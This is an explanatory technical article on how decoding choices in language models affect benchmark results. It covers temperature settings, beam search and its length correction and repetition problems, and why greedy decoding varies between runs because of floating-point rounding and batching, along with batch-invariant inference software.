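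In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) tested 53 models on grammar and translation in 30 languages. When a reasoning model didn't accept temperature 0, they left the temperature unset and still listed the result under temperature 0, with an asterisk. Anyone who copies the score without the asterisk misreports a sampled score as a greedy one.

Using the default temperature instead of 0 usually made little difference on the grammar and translation tasks tested by Burkert and colleagues. They compared the two settings on five hosted models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, using about 600 items per model for each task. They treated the settings as equivalent if the difference was reliably within 5% of the scale, which was true for four of the five models on each task. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 3.4 points on grammar at its default temperature, and Qwen 3.6 Max lost 4% of the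 scale on translation. But the grammar task asks for a one-word answer and the translation task for a sentence or two, so a model has less room to get stuck repeating itself than in a long solution to an AIME problem.

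## How beam search works and what it does to accuracy

Beam search extends several partial texts at once and compares them after every token, whereas greedy decoding extends only one and never revises a token it has chosen. On short mathematics and programming problems, beam search usually raises an ordinary model's score by 2 or 3 points over greedy decoding. It also takes more time and memory, and the more probable text it finds is sometimes a worse answer.

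### The algorithm

The number of partial texts is the beam width, $k$. Each partial text has a score, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$s(y_1,\dots,y_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer. Adding logarithms ranks texts in the same order as multiplying probabilities, but avoids products too small for a computer to store. The search then runs as follows:

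1. Compute the probabilities of the first token and keep the $k$ most probable tokens.
2. For each partial text, compute the probability of every possible next token. With a width of 4 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this gives 200,000 candidates.
3. Score each candidate by adding the new token's log-probability to the score of the text it extends.
4. Keep the $k$ candidates with the highest scores and discard the rest.
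5. Set aside any text that has reached the end-of-text token, and return to step 2 with the others.
6. When the stopping rule is met, return the finished text with the best score.

Step 4 ranks all the candidates together, so two of the candidates it keeps may extend the same partial text while another partial text drops out. With a beam width of 1, beam search is the same as greedy decoding.

Beam search can use different stopping rules, so two evaluators with the same beam width can get different answers. *Generation*, Hugging Face's reference page for the open-source library Transformers, describes three options. The search can stop as soon as $k$ texts are complete, or continue until no unfinished text could still score higher than the finished ones. The default is a rule of thumb that stops when a better text is very unlikely.

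A two-token example shows how beam search can find a text that greedy decoding misses. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the second token completes the text:

| Text | First token | Second token | Whole text | Score (sum of logs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first continuation | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| A, second continuation | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | −1.71 |
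| A, third continuation | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | −2.12 |
| B, first continuation | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | −1.02 |
| B, second continuation | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | −3.22 |

Greedy decoding takes A, then A's best continuation, and returns a text with probability 0.30. A beam of width 2 keeps both A and B after the first step. After the second step, B followed by its first continuation has the best score, so beam search returns that text, which has probability 0.36.

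Beam search still leaves most possible texts unexamined. If the third most probable first token led to a more probable text, a beam of width 2 would miss it. Beam search can even return a less probable text than greedy decoding. This happens when the greedy text drops out of the beam partway through, although its later tokens would have made it more probable than the texts that stayed in.

### Correcting for length

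A log-probability is never positive, so every extra token lowers a text's score or leaves it unchanged. Summed scores therefore favour short texts. For example, a 5-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.8 has a total probability of 0.33. A 20-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.9 has a total probability of only 0.12, even though each of its tokens is more probable.

In extreme cases the most probable text is empty. Suppose a model assigns a 1% probability to ending its answer immediately, and the best full answer has 20 tokens with probability 0.75 each. The full answer's total probability is about 0.3%, so a search that always finds the most probable text would return nothing. A narrow beam avoids this as long as the end-of-text token isn't among the top few candidates at the first step, but a wider beam is more likely to include it.

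The usual remedy is to divide the score by a power of the text's length:

$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{s(y_1,\dots,y_L)}{L^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the score is not corrected. With $\alpha = 1$, the default in Transformers, the corrected score is the average log-probability per token. In the example above, this is −0.22 for the short answer and −0.11 for the long one, so the long answer ranks higher. The two scores are equal when $\alpha$ is about 0.46. Transformers calls this setting the "length penalty", which is confusing because positive values favour longer texts.

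### Why the most probable text may be a poor answer

Language model training does not directly measure whether text is true, so high probability means "typical, not correct", as Aboulalaâ puts it. Better search therefore improves accuracy only to the extent that the typical answer is also correct.

Another difficulty is that beam search scores each exact wording separately, so an answer's probability can be split among several wordings. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda et al., 2026) lists the ten texts beam search found when a small Gemma model was asked which Beethoven symphony is known as the Pastoral. The correct answer appeared as "sixth" (0.314), "6" (0.169), "6th" (0.104) and "six" (0.023), which add up to 0.61. The top-ranked text was correct in this case. But if a correct answer had three wordings with probability 0.2 each and a wrong answer had one wording with probability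 0.3, beam search would return the wrong one.

Short, vague answers also have an advantage because they can be more probable than specific ones. When Fadeeva and colleagues asked a language model what killed the singer Kathleen Ferrier, who died of breast cancer, it assigned "cancer" a probability of 0.228 and "breast cancer" 0.089.

Beam search's best-known failure is repetition. In *Local Temperature Beam Search*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) had GPT-2 models continue passages of web text for up to 128 tokens. The results below are for the smallest model, with a beam width of 10 and a top-p of 0.8. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a lower value means a more probable text.

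| Text | Repeated four-token sequences (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 56.7 | 1.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 49.7 | 1.82 |
| Top-p sampling | 4.1 | 4.31 |
| Written by people | 1.8 | not reported |

Beam search found more probable but more repetitive text than greedy decoding. The model assigned an average probability of 0.92 to the four-token sequences it repeated, although only about 2% of four-token sequences in human text are repeats.

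Training a model to chat greatly reduces repetition. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B on continuing news articles. On a measure of diversity where low scores mean heavy repetition, the base model scored 2.9 with beam search and 1.8 with greedy decoding. The chat version scored 87.2 and 87.7.

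Whether a more probable output is a better one also depends on the task. Researchers found that in the specialised models that preceded general-purpose ones, beam search did better than sampling in translation and worse in storytelling. This is because a translation has to stay close to its source, which leaves few good options, while a story can continue in many ways. Shi and colleagues found much the same pattern in newer base models. Mathematics problems resemble translation in this respect.

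### What "beam search with temperature" can mean

Ordinary beam search makes no random draws, so "beam search with temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9" in a paper could mean any of several procedures.

The decoding method may be ordinary beam search, with the other settings unused. In version 4 of Transformers, two settings determine the decoding rule: the number of beams and `do_sample`, which is off by default.

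| Number of beams | `do_sample` | Decoding rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | greedy decoding |
| 1 | on | sampling |
| 2 or more | off | ordinary beam search |
| 2 or more | on | beam search with sampling |

An older page of Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes this switch as enabling top-k and top-p sampling. The documentation for OpenVINO, another toolkit for running models, lists temperature, top-k and top-p as settings for random sampling. An evaluator who asks for four beams and a temperature of 0.7 but leaves sampling off will therefore most likely get ordinary beam search, making the reported temperature misleading. A setting can also take effect without being chosen, because turning sampling on applies a top-k limit of 50 tokens unless the evaluator or the model's configuration file sets another.

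With sampling switched on, beam search in Transformers becomes a hybrid. According to the library's guide to *generation strategies*, it samples at each step but still discards the low-probability texts between steps. Because it picks candidates at random, this version of beam search is not deterministic. Tan and colleagues suggest that their p-less method could do the sampling within each beam. Older hybrids include delayed beam search, which samples the first few tokens and then switches to ordinary beam search.

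Software could also apply the temperature to the probabilities and then run beam search without any random draw. Temperature has no effect on greedy decoding, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest. It can affect beam search, which adds up scores from several steps. In the two-token example, a temperature of 0.5 raises A's probability from 0.6 to 0.69 and that of its best continuation from 0.5 to 0.66, for a combined probability of 0.46. The probability of the best text starting with B falls to 0.30, so a beam of width 2 now returns the same text as greedy decoding. As the temperature approaches 0, the greedy text's probability approaches 1, so beam search can't find a more probable text. Truncation can have the same effect. A top-p of 0.5 keeps only token A at the first step, so B never enters the beam.

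Lee and colleagues use temperature inside a deterministic beam search to prevent repetition. When the most probable next token would repeat an earlier sequence of two or more tokens, they raise the temperature for that beam at that step, and they raise it further for longer repeats:

$$\tau_n = \tau + \gamma (n-1)$$

Here $n$ is the length of the repeated sequence, $\tau$ is the normal temperature and $\gamma$ sets how fast the temperature rises. The higher temperature lowers the probability of the repeated token. Because a beam's score is the sum of its token scores, this reduction stays in the total and may cause the beam to be dropped later. The method cut the share of repeated four-token sequences in the smallest GPT-2 model's output from 56.7% to 1.5%. Lee and colleagues tested it on continuing web text and Wikipedia articles. In mathematics it could lower accuracy, as an ordinary repetition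 penalty can.

### Accuracy on mathematics, science and programming

Shi and colleagues give the broadest comparison of beam search with greedy decoding, testing beam widths of 4 and 8 on 19 models from 2023 and 2024. The table shows GSM8K accuracy, in percent, for the nine model families that have both a base version and a version trained to follow instructions ("chat").

| Model | Base, greedy | Base, beam | Chat, greedy | Chat, beam |
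|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 13.9 | 17.2 | 24.8 | 28.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 28.8 | 29.6 | 34.6 | 39.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 57.4 | 59.4 | 51.9 | 50.9 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 12.0 | 13.1 | 22.1 | 27.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 53.2 | 57.3 | 48.3 | 51.5 |
| MPT-7B | 8.6 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.9 | 46.7 | 43.8 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 19.0 | 18.2 | 50.1 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.5 | 51.2 | 69.6 | 71.0 |

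(The base models saw eight worked examples in the prompt and the chat models saw none, so base and chat scores aren't comparable with each other.)

Beam search scored higher for 15 of these 18 models and for the nineteenth, Vicuna-7B, which rose from 18.0% to 25.5%. The average gain over all 19 models was 2.5 points, or about 32 questions. On MBPP, a set of 500 short programming tasks, beam search scored higher for 17 of the 19, with an average gain of 2.1 points. This pattern is too consistent to be due to chance, although some of the individual differences are small enough that they could be.

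The comparison slightly favors beam search, because Shi and colleagues reported the better of the two widths for each dataset, while greedy decoding has no setting to tune. For the two versions of Llama-2-7B, they also tested beam search with one width for all tasks, and most of its advantage remained. They expressed each score as a percentage of the best method's score on the same task, and averaged these percentages over all their tasks. For the chat version, greedy decoding averaged 87.9%, while beam search averaged 96.4% with the best width for each task and 95.0% with a width of 8 throughout. For the base version, the averages were 78.5% for greedy decoding, 81.0% for beam search with the best widths and 80.7% with a fixed width of 4.

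Shi and colleagues also conclude that chat models depend less on the decoding method than base models do. That is true of the full set of 14 methods they compared, mainly because the worst sampling methods hurt chat models much less. But the gap between greedy decoding and beam search was no smaller for chat models. On GSM8K, the average gain from beam search was 3.0 points for the chat models and 1.9 for the base models.

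Beam search did worse on some other tasks. With it, the base version of Llama-2-7B scored 5.3 points lower on one of two news summarisation tests, measured by overlap with a reference summary. Its scores rose slightly in three of four translation directions and fell slightly in the fourth, English to Chinese.

Tan and colleagues ran a smaller comparison, which includes a science benchmark, on Mistral-7B with greedy decoding, two beam widths and their own p-less sampling at temperature 1. The first four columns give accuracy in percent. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and QASC questions require combining facts. The last column shows how often an automated judge preferred the model's story to one the same model wrote with plain sampling.

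| Decoding rule | CommonsenseQA | GPQA | GSM8K | QASC | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 68.4 | 23.4 | 57.6 | 74.7 | 60.3 |
| Beam search, width 3 | 70.3 | 23.9 | 60.4 | 74.3 | 59.7 |
| Beam search, width 5 | 71.3 | 26.1 | 61.6 | 73.5 | 56.9 |
| p-less sampling | 69.9 | 25.7 | 57.5 | 74.5 | 68.9 |

On GSM8K, beam search with a width of 5 scores 4.0 points higher than greedy decoding. Shi and colleagues found a similar gain of 5.3 points for the chat version of Mistral-7B. This similarity is reassuring because the two papers' greedy scores for Mistral-7B differ by 14 points, which suggests that they used different prompts or model versions.

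The GPQA result is much weaker evidence, because the 2.7-point gain is about 12 questions on the full set and Mistral-7B again scores close to chance on this test.

Tan and colleagues write that p-less sampling generally matches or beats beam search on these four tests, except on GSM8K. But in their table, a beam of width 5 scores higher than p-less sampling on three of the four. P-less sampling clearly leads only on stories, where widening the beam made results worse.

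### What beam search costs and where people still use it

Shi and colleagues measured the speed of Llama-2-7B on a single graphics processor, with one request at a time. Beam search and a variant that forces the beams to differ took 1.13 to 1.41 times as long as greedy decoding, and the ratio grew as the output lengthened from 128 to 1,024 tokens. The slowdown was modest, probably because a processor handling one request has spare capacity to extend several texts at once. On a busy server, each extra beam would use capacity that could serve another request. Beams also need memory, and the Transformers library has a low-memory mode that processes them one after another.

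For mathematics, sampling many answers and taking the most common one is often a better use of extra computing power than beam search. It also counts different wordings of the same answer together. With 20 samples at temperature 0.9, this method raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy on GSM8K to 36.9%, compared with 28.8% for beam search and 24.8% for greedy decoding. However, it required generating 20 full answers, while beam search used a width of 8.

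Beam search is mostly an option for people who run open-weight models themselves. Shi and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI's interface for ChatGPT and GPT-4 offered only temperature and top-p. They recommend beam search or diverse beam search with chat models for users who don't have time to tune settings.

A newer use is to estimate how certain a model is of its answer. The usual method samples several answers and checks how well they agree with the one the model gave. With very short answers, much of that work goes to waste. Fadeeva and colleagues found that 30% to 50% of sampled answers of two to four tokens duplicated an earlier sample. Beam search returns distinct texts along with their probabilities, so they used ten beams instead of ten samples and gave each text a weight in proportion to its probability:

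$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i \,(1 - \text{similarity}_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of text $i$, and the similarity, between 0 and 1, measures how close the text is in meaning to the model's answer. The uncertainty $U$ is high when probable alternatives differ in meaning from the answer.

Fadeeva and colleagues compared uncertainty estimates based on beams with estimates based on samples, using six question-answering datasets. They scored how well the estimates picked out bad answers, with 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Among base models, switching from samples to beams raised the score from 0.505 to 0.543 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.477 to 0.478 for Qwen 3 8B. They limited answers to 20 tokens, and the advantage of beams had become negligible by about 7 tokens.

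A reasoning model may write thousands of times as much. The accuracy results above come from ordinary models, most of which wrote short solutions, so they are a poor guide to beam search on long chains of thought. Tan and colleagues tested one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but compared only sampling methods on it.

Beam search may improve accuracy less on the long outputs of reasoning models, or even reduce it. After thousands of steps, the surviving beams are likely to share nearly all their text, so the search can no longer undo an early mistake. Reasoning models are also prone to loops under greedy decoding, and beam search favours repeated text even more strongly. Suppose a model repeats itself with an average token probability of 0.92, as GPT-2 did, and writes a correct solution with an average of 0.8. With the default length correction, the loop scores −0.08 and beats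 the solution, which scores −0.22. If the search continues as long as any unfinished text could still win, the loop could keep it running until the token limit.

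## Whether greedy decoding gives the same result twice

Greedy decoding does not sample randomly, but it can still produce different text when an evaluator reruns the same prompt. Rounding errors in the logits depend on the hardware and on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. In one experiment, a reasoning model's greedy score on AIME 2024 ranged from 36.7% to 53.3% when only the batch size and the number of GPUs changed. A model that runs on one machine and processes one request at a time can produce exactly the same text on each run.

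### How rounding changes an answer

Computers store most fractions approximately. Language models commonly use one of three number formats, which differ in how finely they divide the number line:

| Format | Total bits | Bits for the fraction | Step just above 1 | Step between 16 and 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 7 | 0.0078 | 0.125 |
| FP16 | 16 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.016 |
| FP32 | 32 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.0000019 |

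Because the computer rounds after each addition, the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1 has two possible results in BF16, where the next number after 1 is 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so adding 1 gives 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1, because 0.0016 is less than half the gap, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1 again for the same reason. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

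*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, gives a more extreme example. Adding four numbers and their negatives on a computer in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, although the true sum is zero.

Each logit is a sum of a few thousand products, and the numbers in that sum come from many earlier sums in the network. Adding the numbers in a different order can therefore change the logits slightly. Usually the largest logit stays the largest, and greedy decoding selects the same token. But when the two most probable tokens have almost equal probability, the change can reverse their ranking, and greedy decoding then selects the other token.

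Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, recorded one of these flips. Two greedy runs in BF16 gave identical answers to the same question until the next word could be either "know" or "have". One run chose "know", which had a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". The other chose "have", which had 46.65% against 46.64% for "know".

A lead of almost 6 points corresponds to two logits 0.125 apart, which is a single step for BF16 numbers between 16 and 32. If the model's logits were in that range, moving one of them by one step was enough to erase the lead.

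After the flip, each run continues from its own word, and the two texts can go on to differ completely.

### How much greedy scores vary between configurations

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on two reasoning models and two ordinary ones, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ran each model with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, covering every combination of two types of graphics processor (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two or four processors, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They then repeated everything in each of the three number formats. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points:

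| Model | BF16, AIME 2024 | BF16, MATH-500 | FP16, AIME 2024 | FP16, MATH-500 | FP32, AIME 2024 | FP32, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 1.04 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 6.00 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.13 |

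(The paper prints some of the zeros as numbers like 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁷, which are themselves rounding errors.)

In FP32, the scores barely changed. In BF16, the most common format, the AIME score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 points, or nearly three problems out of 30. Across the six configurations with A100 processors, the model solved between 11 and 16 problems in BF16 and always 13 in FP32. On three sets of programming problems, the standard deviations in BF16 ranged from 0.4 to 2.3 points across the four models.

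FP16 gave steadier scores than BF16 in most cases. The exceptions, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on AIME, may be due to chance, because a standard deviation from 12 runs of 30 problems is a rough estimate.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more vulnerable because they write much longer texts and their top two tokens often have nearly the same probability. But the AIME scores exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of model. With sampling, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solves only about 11% of the AIME problems and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about 4%, so they have few correct answers to lose. On MATH-500, where all four models solve a fair number of problems, their standard deviations in BF16 are much closer together.

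The texts varied far more than the scores. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B ran MATH-500 in BF16 under 12 configurations, its outputs differed on 99.6% of the problems, and the first difference came after an average of 65 tokens. In FP16, outputs differed on 86% of the problems, with the first difference at around token 395. In FP32, they differed on 5.8%, with the first difference at token 1,826. Yet even in BF16, accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 1 point. Many token changes just replace one suitable word with another, and a different solution can still reach the same answer.

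Response length also varied a lot. For the same AIME problem, the length of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answer in BF16 had an average standard deviation of 9,190 tokens across configurations. Loops are a likely reason, since a flip may send one run into a loop that lasts until the 32,768-token limit while another run finishes normally. Yuan and colleagues point out that differences this large make it hard to tell whether a method for shortening reasoning models' answers has worked.

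No configuration was clearly safe from variation. In BF16, the probability of the top token typically varied by around 0.4 percentage points between configurations, compared with less than 0.1 in FP16. It varied slightly more with small batches than with large ones. Using four GPUs instead of two usually increased the variation on the L40S but often not on the A100. None of these patterns appeared clearly in accuracy, because a small change in probability affects the score only if it changes a token that the answer depends on.

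### What higher precision costs

The simplest remedy is to run the model in FP32, but Yuan and colleagues report that this doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. They therefore built LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it, so the arithmetic is still in FP32. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32. In their tests on the A100, it gave the same AIME score in all six configurations, and the output text differed on fewer than 3.4% of MATH-500 problems.

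They advise evaluators with enough compute to sample several answers per question and report the mean accuracy, the average length and error bars. They advise anyone who reports a single greedy run to use FP32.

Their own results support the first recommendation. The table compares the standard deviation of accuracy on AIME 2024 across the six A100 configurations, in BF16:

| Model | One greedy run | Average of 16 samples | Average of 64 samples |
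|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.44 | 1.72 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5.87 | 1.51 | 0.88 |

An average over sampled runs was therefore much more reproducible than a greedy score. It was also higher. In FP32, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 43.3% with greedy decoding and about 54% with sampling, which fits the earlier evidence on looping.

Yuan and colleagues attribute most of the remaining variation between the sampled averages to numerical noise from rounding, but their results for the reasoning models don't clearly separate it from sampling noise. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the standard deviation with 16 samples was lower in FP32 (1.18) than in BF16 (1.72), but with 64 samples it was higher in FP32 (0.74) than in BF16 (0.37). The effect is clearest for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose sampled AIME score in FP32 was exactly the same in all six configurations,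 presumably because it generated the same answers every time.

FP32 helps only if both evaluators use it. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) examines differences in number format between runs, which can also change the greedy text. Its proposed fix makes the outputs more similar and adds less than 4% to response time in small batches, but it doesn't guarantee identical texts.

### Why the same server can give different answers

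Yuan and colleagues changed the hardware and batch size on purpose. But people also get different answers with greedy decoding from a server whose hardware and settings stay the same.

A common explanation for differences between runs is timing. A graphics processor has many cores that work at once. If each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on which cores finish first.

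Some programs for graphics processors add numbers in whatever order they arrive, but Thinking Machines Lab argues that this doesn't happen when a language model generates text, because a typical model doesn't need any of those programs to compute its logits. In the company's test, multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times gave bit-for-bit identical results, even though the cores were working in parallel.

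The company instead blames the size of the batch. Suppose a processor must add 100 numbers for each request. With hundreds of requests in the batch, it can give each core a whole request, and the core adds its 100 numbers in order. With only a few requests, this would leave most cores idle, so the software may divide each sum among five cores, which add 20 numbers each, and then combine the subtotals. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding.

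A server's load varies, so the same prompt may join a batch of 3 one time and a batch of 40 the next. The same full set of requests always gives the same results, but a user can't see the other requests, so changes in the output look random.

The remedy is to make the computation batch-invariant, which means that a request's output doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. *Detent* (2026) gives a formal definition, which in slightly simplified form is

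$$F(x, s; M, D; B) = F(x, s; M, D; B') \quad \text{for all } B, B'$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $s$ the seed, $M$ the model, and $D$ the deployment, which includes the software version, the type of processor and how the work is divided among processors. $B$ and $B'$ are any two states of the batch. The deployment is the same on both sides, so two batch-invariant servers with different hardware can still give different answers.

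To achieve this, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations in the network that add up long lists of numbers. For matrix multiplication, it divided the work the same way for every batch size, which made the operation about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard version.

Attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, was harder. The list of numbers to be added grows with the text, and software often has to divide it among cores to keep them busy. The usual method divides the list evenly into a number of pieces that depends on how busy the processor is, so a list of 1,000 might become four pieces of 250. Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of the pieces instead, so a list of 1,000 always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

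The company tested the result by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. With the ordinary software, it got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave the birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With the batch-invariant software, all 1,000 texts were identical.

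The batch-invariant software was slower. Generating 1,000 short texts with an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with a version that had improved attention.

### Where the two explanations differ

Both accounts start from rounding and agree that a different order of addition can flip a near-tie, but they disagree about why the order changes. Yuan and colleagues write that the scheduling of parallel threads determines it. Thinking Machines Lab quotes a sentence from that passage, without naming the paper, as an example of the explanation it rejects. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) takes a view similar to Thinking Machines Lab's, that the rounding explanation is true but incomplete because a computation can give the same result every time for one batch and a different result for another.

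Running the same prompt in the same batch on the same machine could give different answers if timing were responsible for the variation, but should always give the same answer if batch size is responsible.

The experiments by Yuan and colleagues can't show which explanation is right, because they compare different configurations instead of repeating one. Every change the team made would matter under either explanation. A new batch size can change how the software divides a sum, and so can a different type or number of processors. Their measurements therefore remain valid even if their remark about thread scheduling is wrong.

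A larger batch doesn't necessarily cause a larger difference in greedy decoding's output. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding, first alone and then in four different batches. In a batch of 8 identical prompts, the output diverged from the solo run at token 58. In batches of 32 and 128 identical prompts, and in a batch of 128 mixed prompts, it matched the output from the solo run. One prompt is not enough to estimate how often batching changes the output.

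FP32 allows the order of addition to change but makes each rounding error so small that it rarely changes which token is chosen. Batch-invariant software keeps the order fixed, so it can use BF16. Batch invariance is enough for an evaluator to get exactly the same text when rerunning a test on the same machine. FP32 helps more with reproducing somebody else's score on different hardware, although it doesn't guarantee the same result.

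### Repeated runs with and without other traffic

In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) repeated benchmark runs on hosted models on a much larger scale. They tested 12 models and 10 reasoning strategies on six tasks, running each combination 30 times. Some strategies ask for an answer directly, while others call the model many times, for example to propose several partial solutions and choose which to continue. Results varied enough between runs to change rankings. On a question-answering test, the leading strategy beat its closest rival in only 77% of paired runs, and the leading model beat its closest rival in 88%.

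They also tested whether greedy decoding would remove this variation. They compared temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7 for three strategies on three tasks, using only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano. Two of the nine combinations were uninformative because, on the sonnet-writing task, one strategy always scored 100% and another always scored 0%. In the other seven, the middle half of the scores was spread about as widely at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases more widely.

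Greedy decoding did not stabilise these systems, but this result doesn't show why. OpenAI's servers process many users' requests together, and nobody outside the company can control how they are batched. All three strategies also take several steps, so a small change in one response can affect every later step. One of them, Fleet of Agents, makes random choices about which partial solutions to continue. Potamitis and colleagues list batching, other server features and randomness in the strategies as possible causes, without deciding between them.

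Another experiment by Potatmitis and colleagues suggests that the search strategies cause part of the variation between runs. In the arithmetic puzzle Game of 24, these strategies normally judge partial solutions with an imperfect score. When the researchers replaced this score with an exact check, the average result improved and the differences between runs shrank. Temperature 0 may therefore be more stable than it was here when an evaluator asks for only one answer per question.

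Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, ran a cleaner test while studying AI agents that order medical tests and drugs. They used two small open models on a single consumer graphics processor, so they controlled all the traffic. Using greedy decoding, they sent three medical prompts to each model, 20 times each with a fixed seed and 20 times each without one. When the machine handled one request at a time, each of the 12 combinations of model, prompt and seed setting produced the same text all 20 times.

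They then repeated the test while the machine was also processing one to three other requests. In four of the 12 combinations, the model now gave two or three different texts over 20 attempts. Fixing the seed didn't prevent this, since greedy decoding doesn't use random numbers.

Only the other traffic had changed, which strongly supports the batch explanation. Timing differences between the cores were also present when the model ran alone, but the output did not vary there. The effect was modest. A prompt that asked for a single number from a patient's notes always gave the same answer, and the different texts for one of the other prompts all recommended the same action.

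*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites larger effects from work by Atil and colleagues, in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature 0. The paper adds that the final answers, such as the chosen letter or number, are often much more stable than the full texts.

### What providers promise

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) found no hosted service that guarantees deterministic output. It quotes Anthropic's warning in its API documentation that even at temperature 0 "identical inputs may produce different outputs across API calls". Batching changes the output because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order in which the numbers are added. *GYROval* is therefore wrong to attribute Anthropic's warning to batching "rather than floating-point non-associativity", which is the technical name for this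 dependence on order.

According to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI's 2024 documentation describes a seed setting and a "system fingerprint", a code that helps users notice when the system behind the model has changed. OpenAI promised only "mostly consistent" results when both stay the same. Setting a seed repeats the random draws but does not control the batch.

Some models may not offer even a seed setting. Potatmitis and colleagues list OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek among the providers whose public interfaces lack one. This contradicts OpenAI's 2024 documentation, unless OpenAI has since changed its interface. On hosted models that reject temperature 0, an evaluator can neither choose greedy decoding nor control the numerical noise.

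### Deterministic modes in current software

People who run open-weight models themselves have better options. vLLM, the program that Yuan and colleagues used, has a batch-invariant mode that a single setting turns on. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* promises output that doesn't depend on batch size or request order, but labels the feature as beta. According to the vLLM guide for version 0.17.0, the mode required recent NVIDIA processors such as the H100, but the latest guide also covers older NVIDIA models and some AMD and Intel hardware.

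SGLang, a similar program, has a deterministic mode that is off by default, according to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*. In this mode, users can also give each request its own seed, so that answers sampled above temperature 0 can be repeated as exactly as greedy ones. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), SGLang's developers report an average slowdown of 34%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's version.

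The slowdown can be larger when only some users need identical answers. *LLM-42* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding one request that needed determinism forced the whole batch through the slower software and cut the number of tokens generated per second by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why people mostly use deterministic modes for debugging and verification. A benchmark run is less affected, because the evaluator usually wants every request to be deterministic and can wait longer.

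Researchers are trying to reduce the loss of speed. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches so that their shape stays the same. The software can then keep most of its fast operations, because they only need to give a request the same result at any position in the batch. *CoRun* also describes a method called Tree-Based Invariant Kernels, which adds numbers in the same order regardless of how many processors share the work. *Detent*, released in November 2026, fixes a set of values before the server starts, so the software still chooses its operations while it runs but the batch can't influence the choice. The paper describes its speed as "near-stock" in its title.

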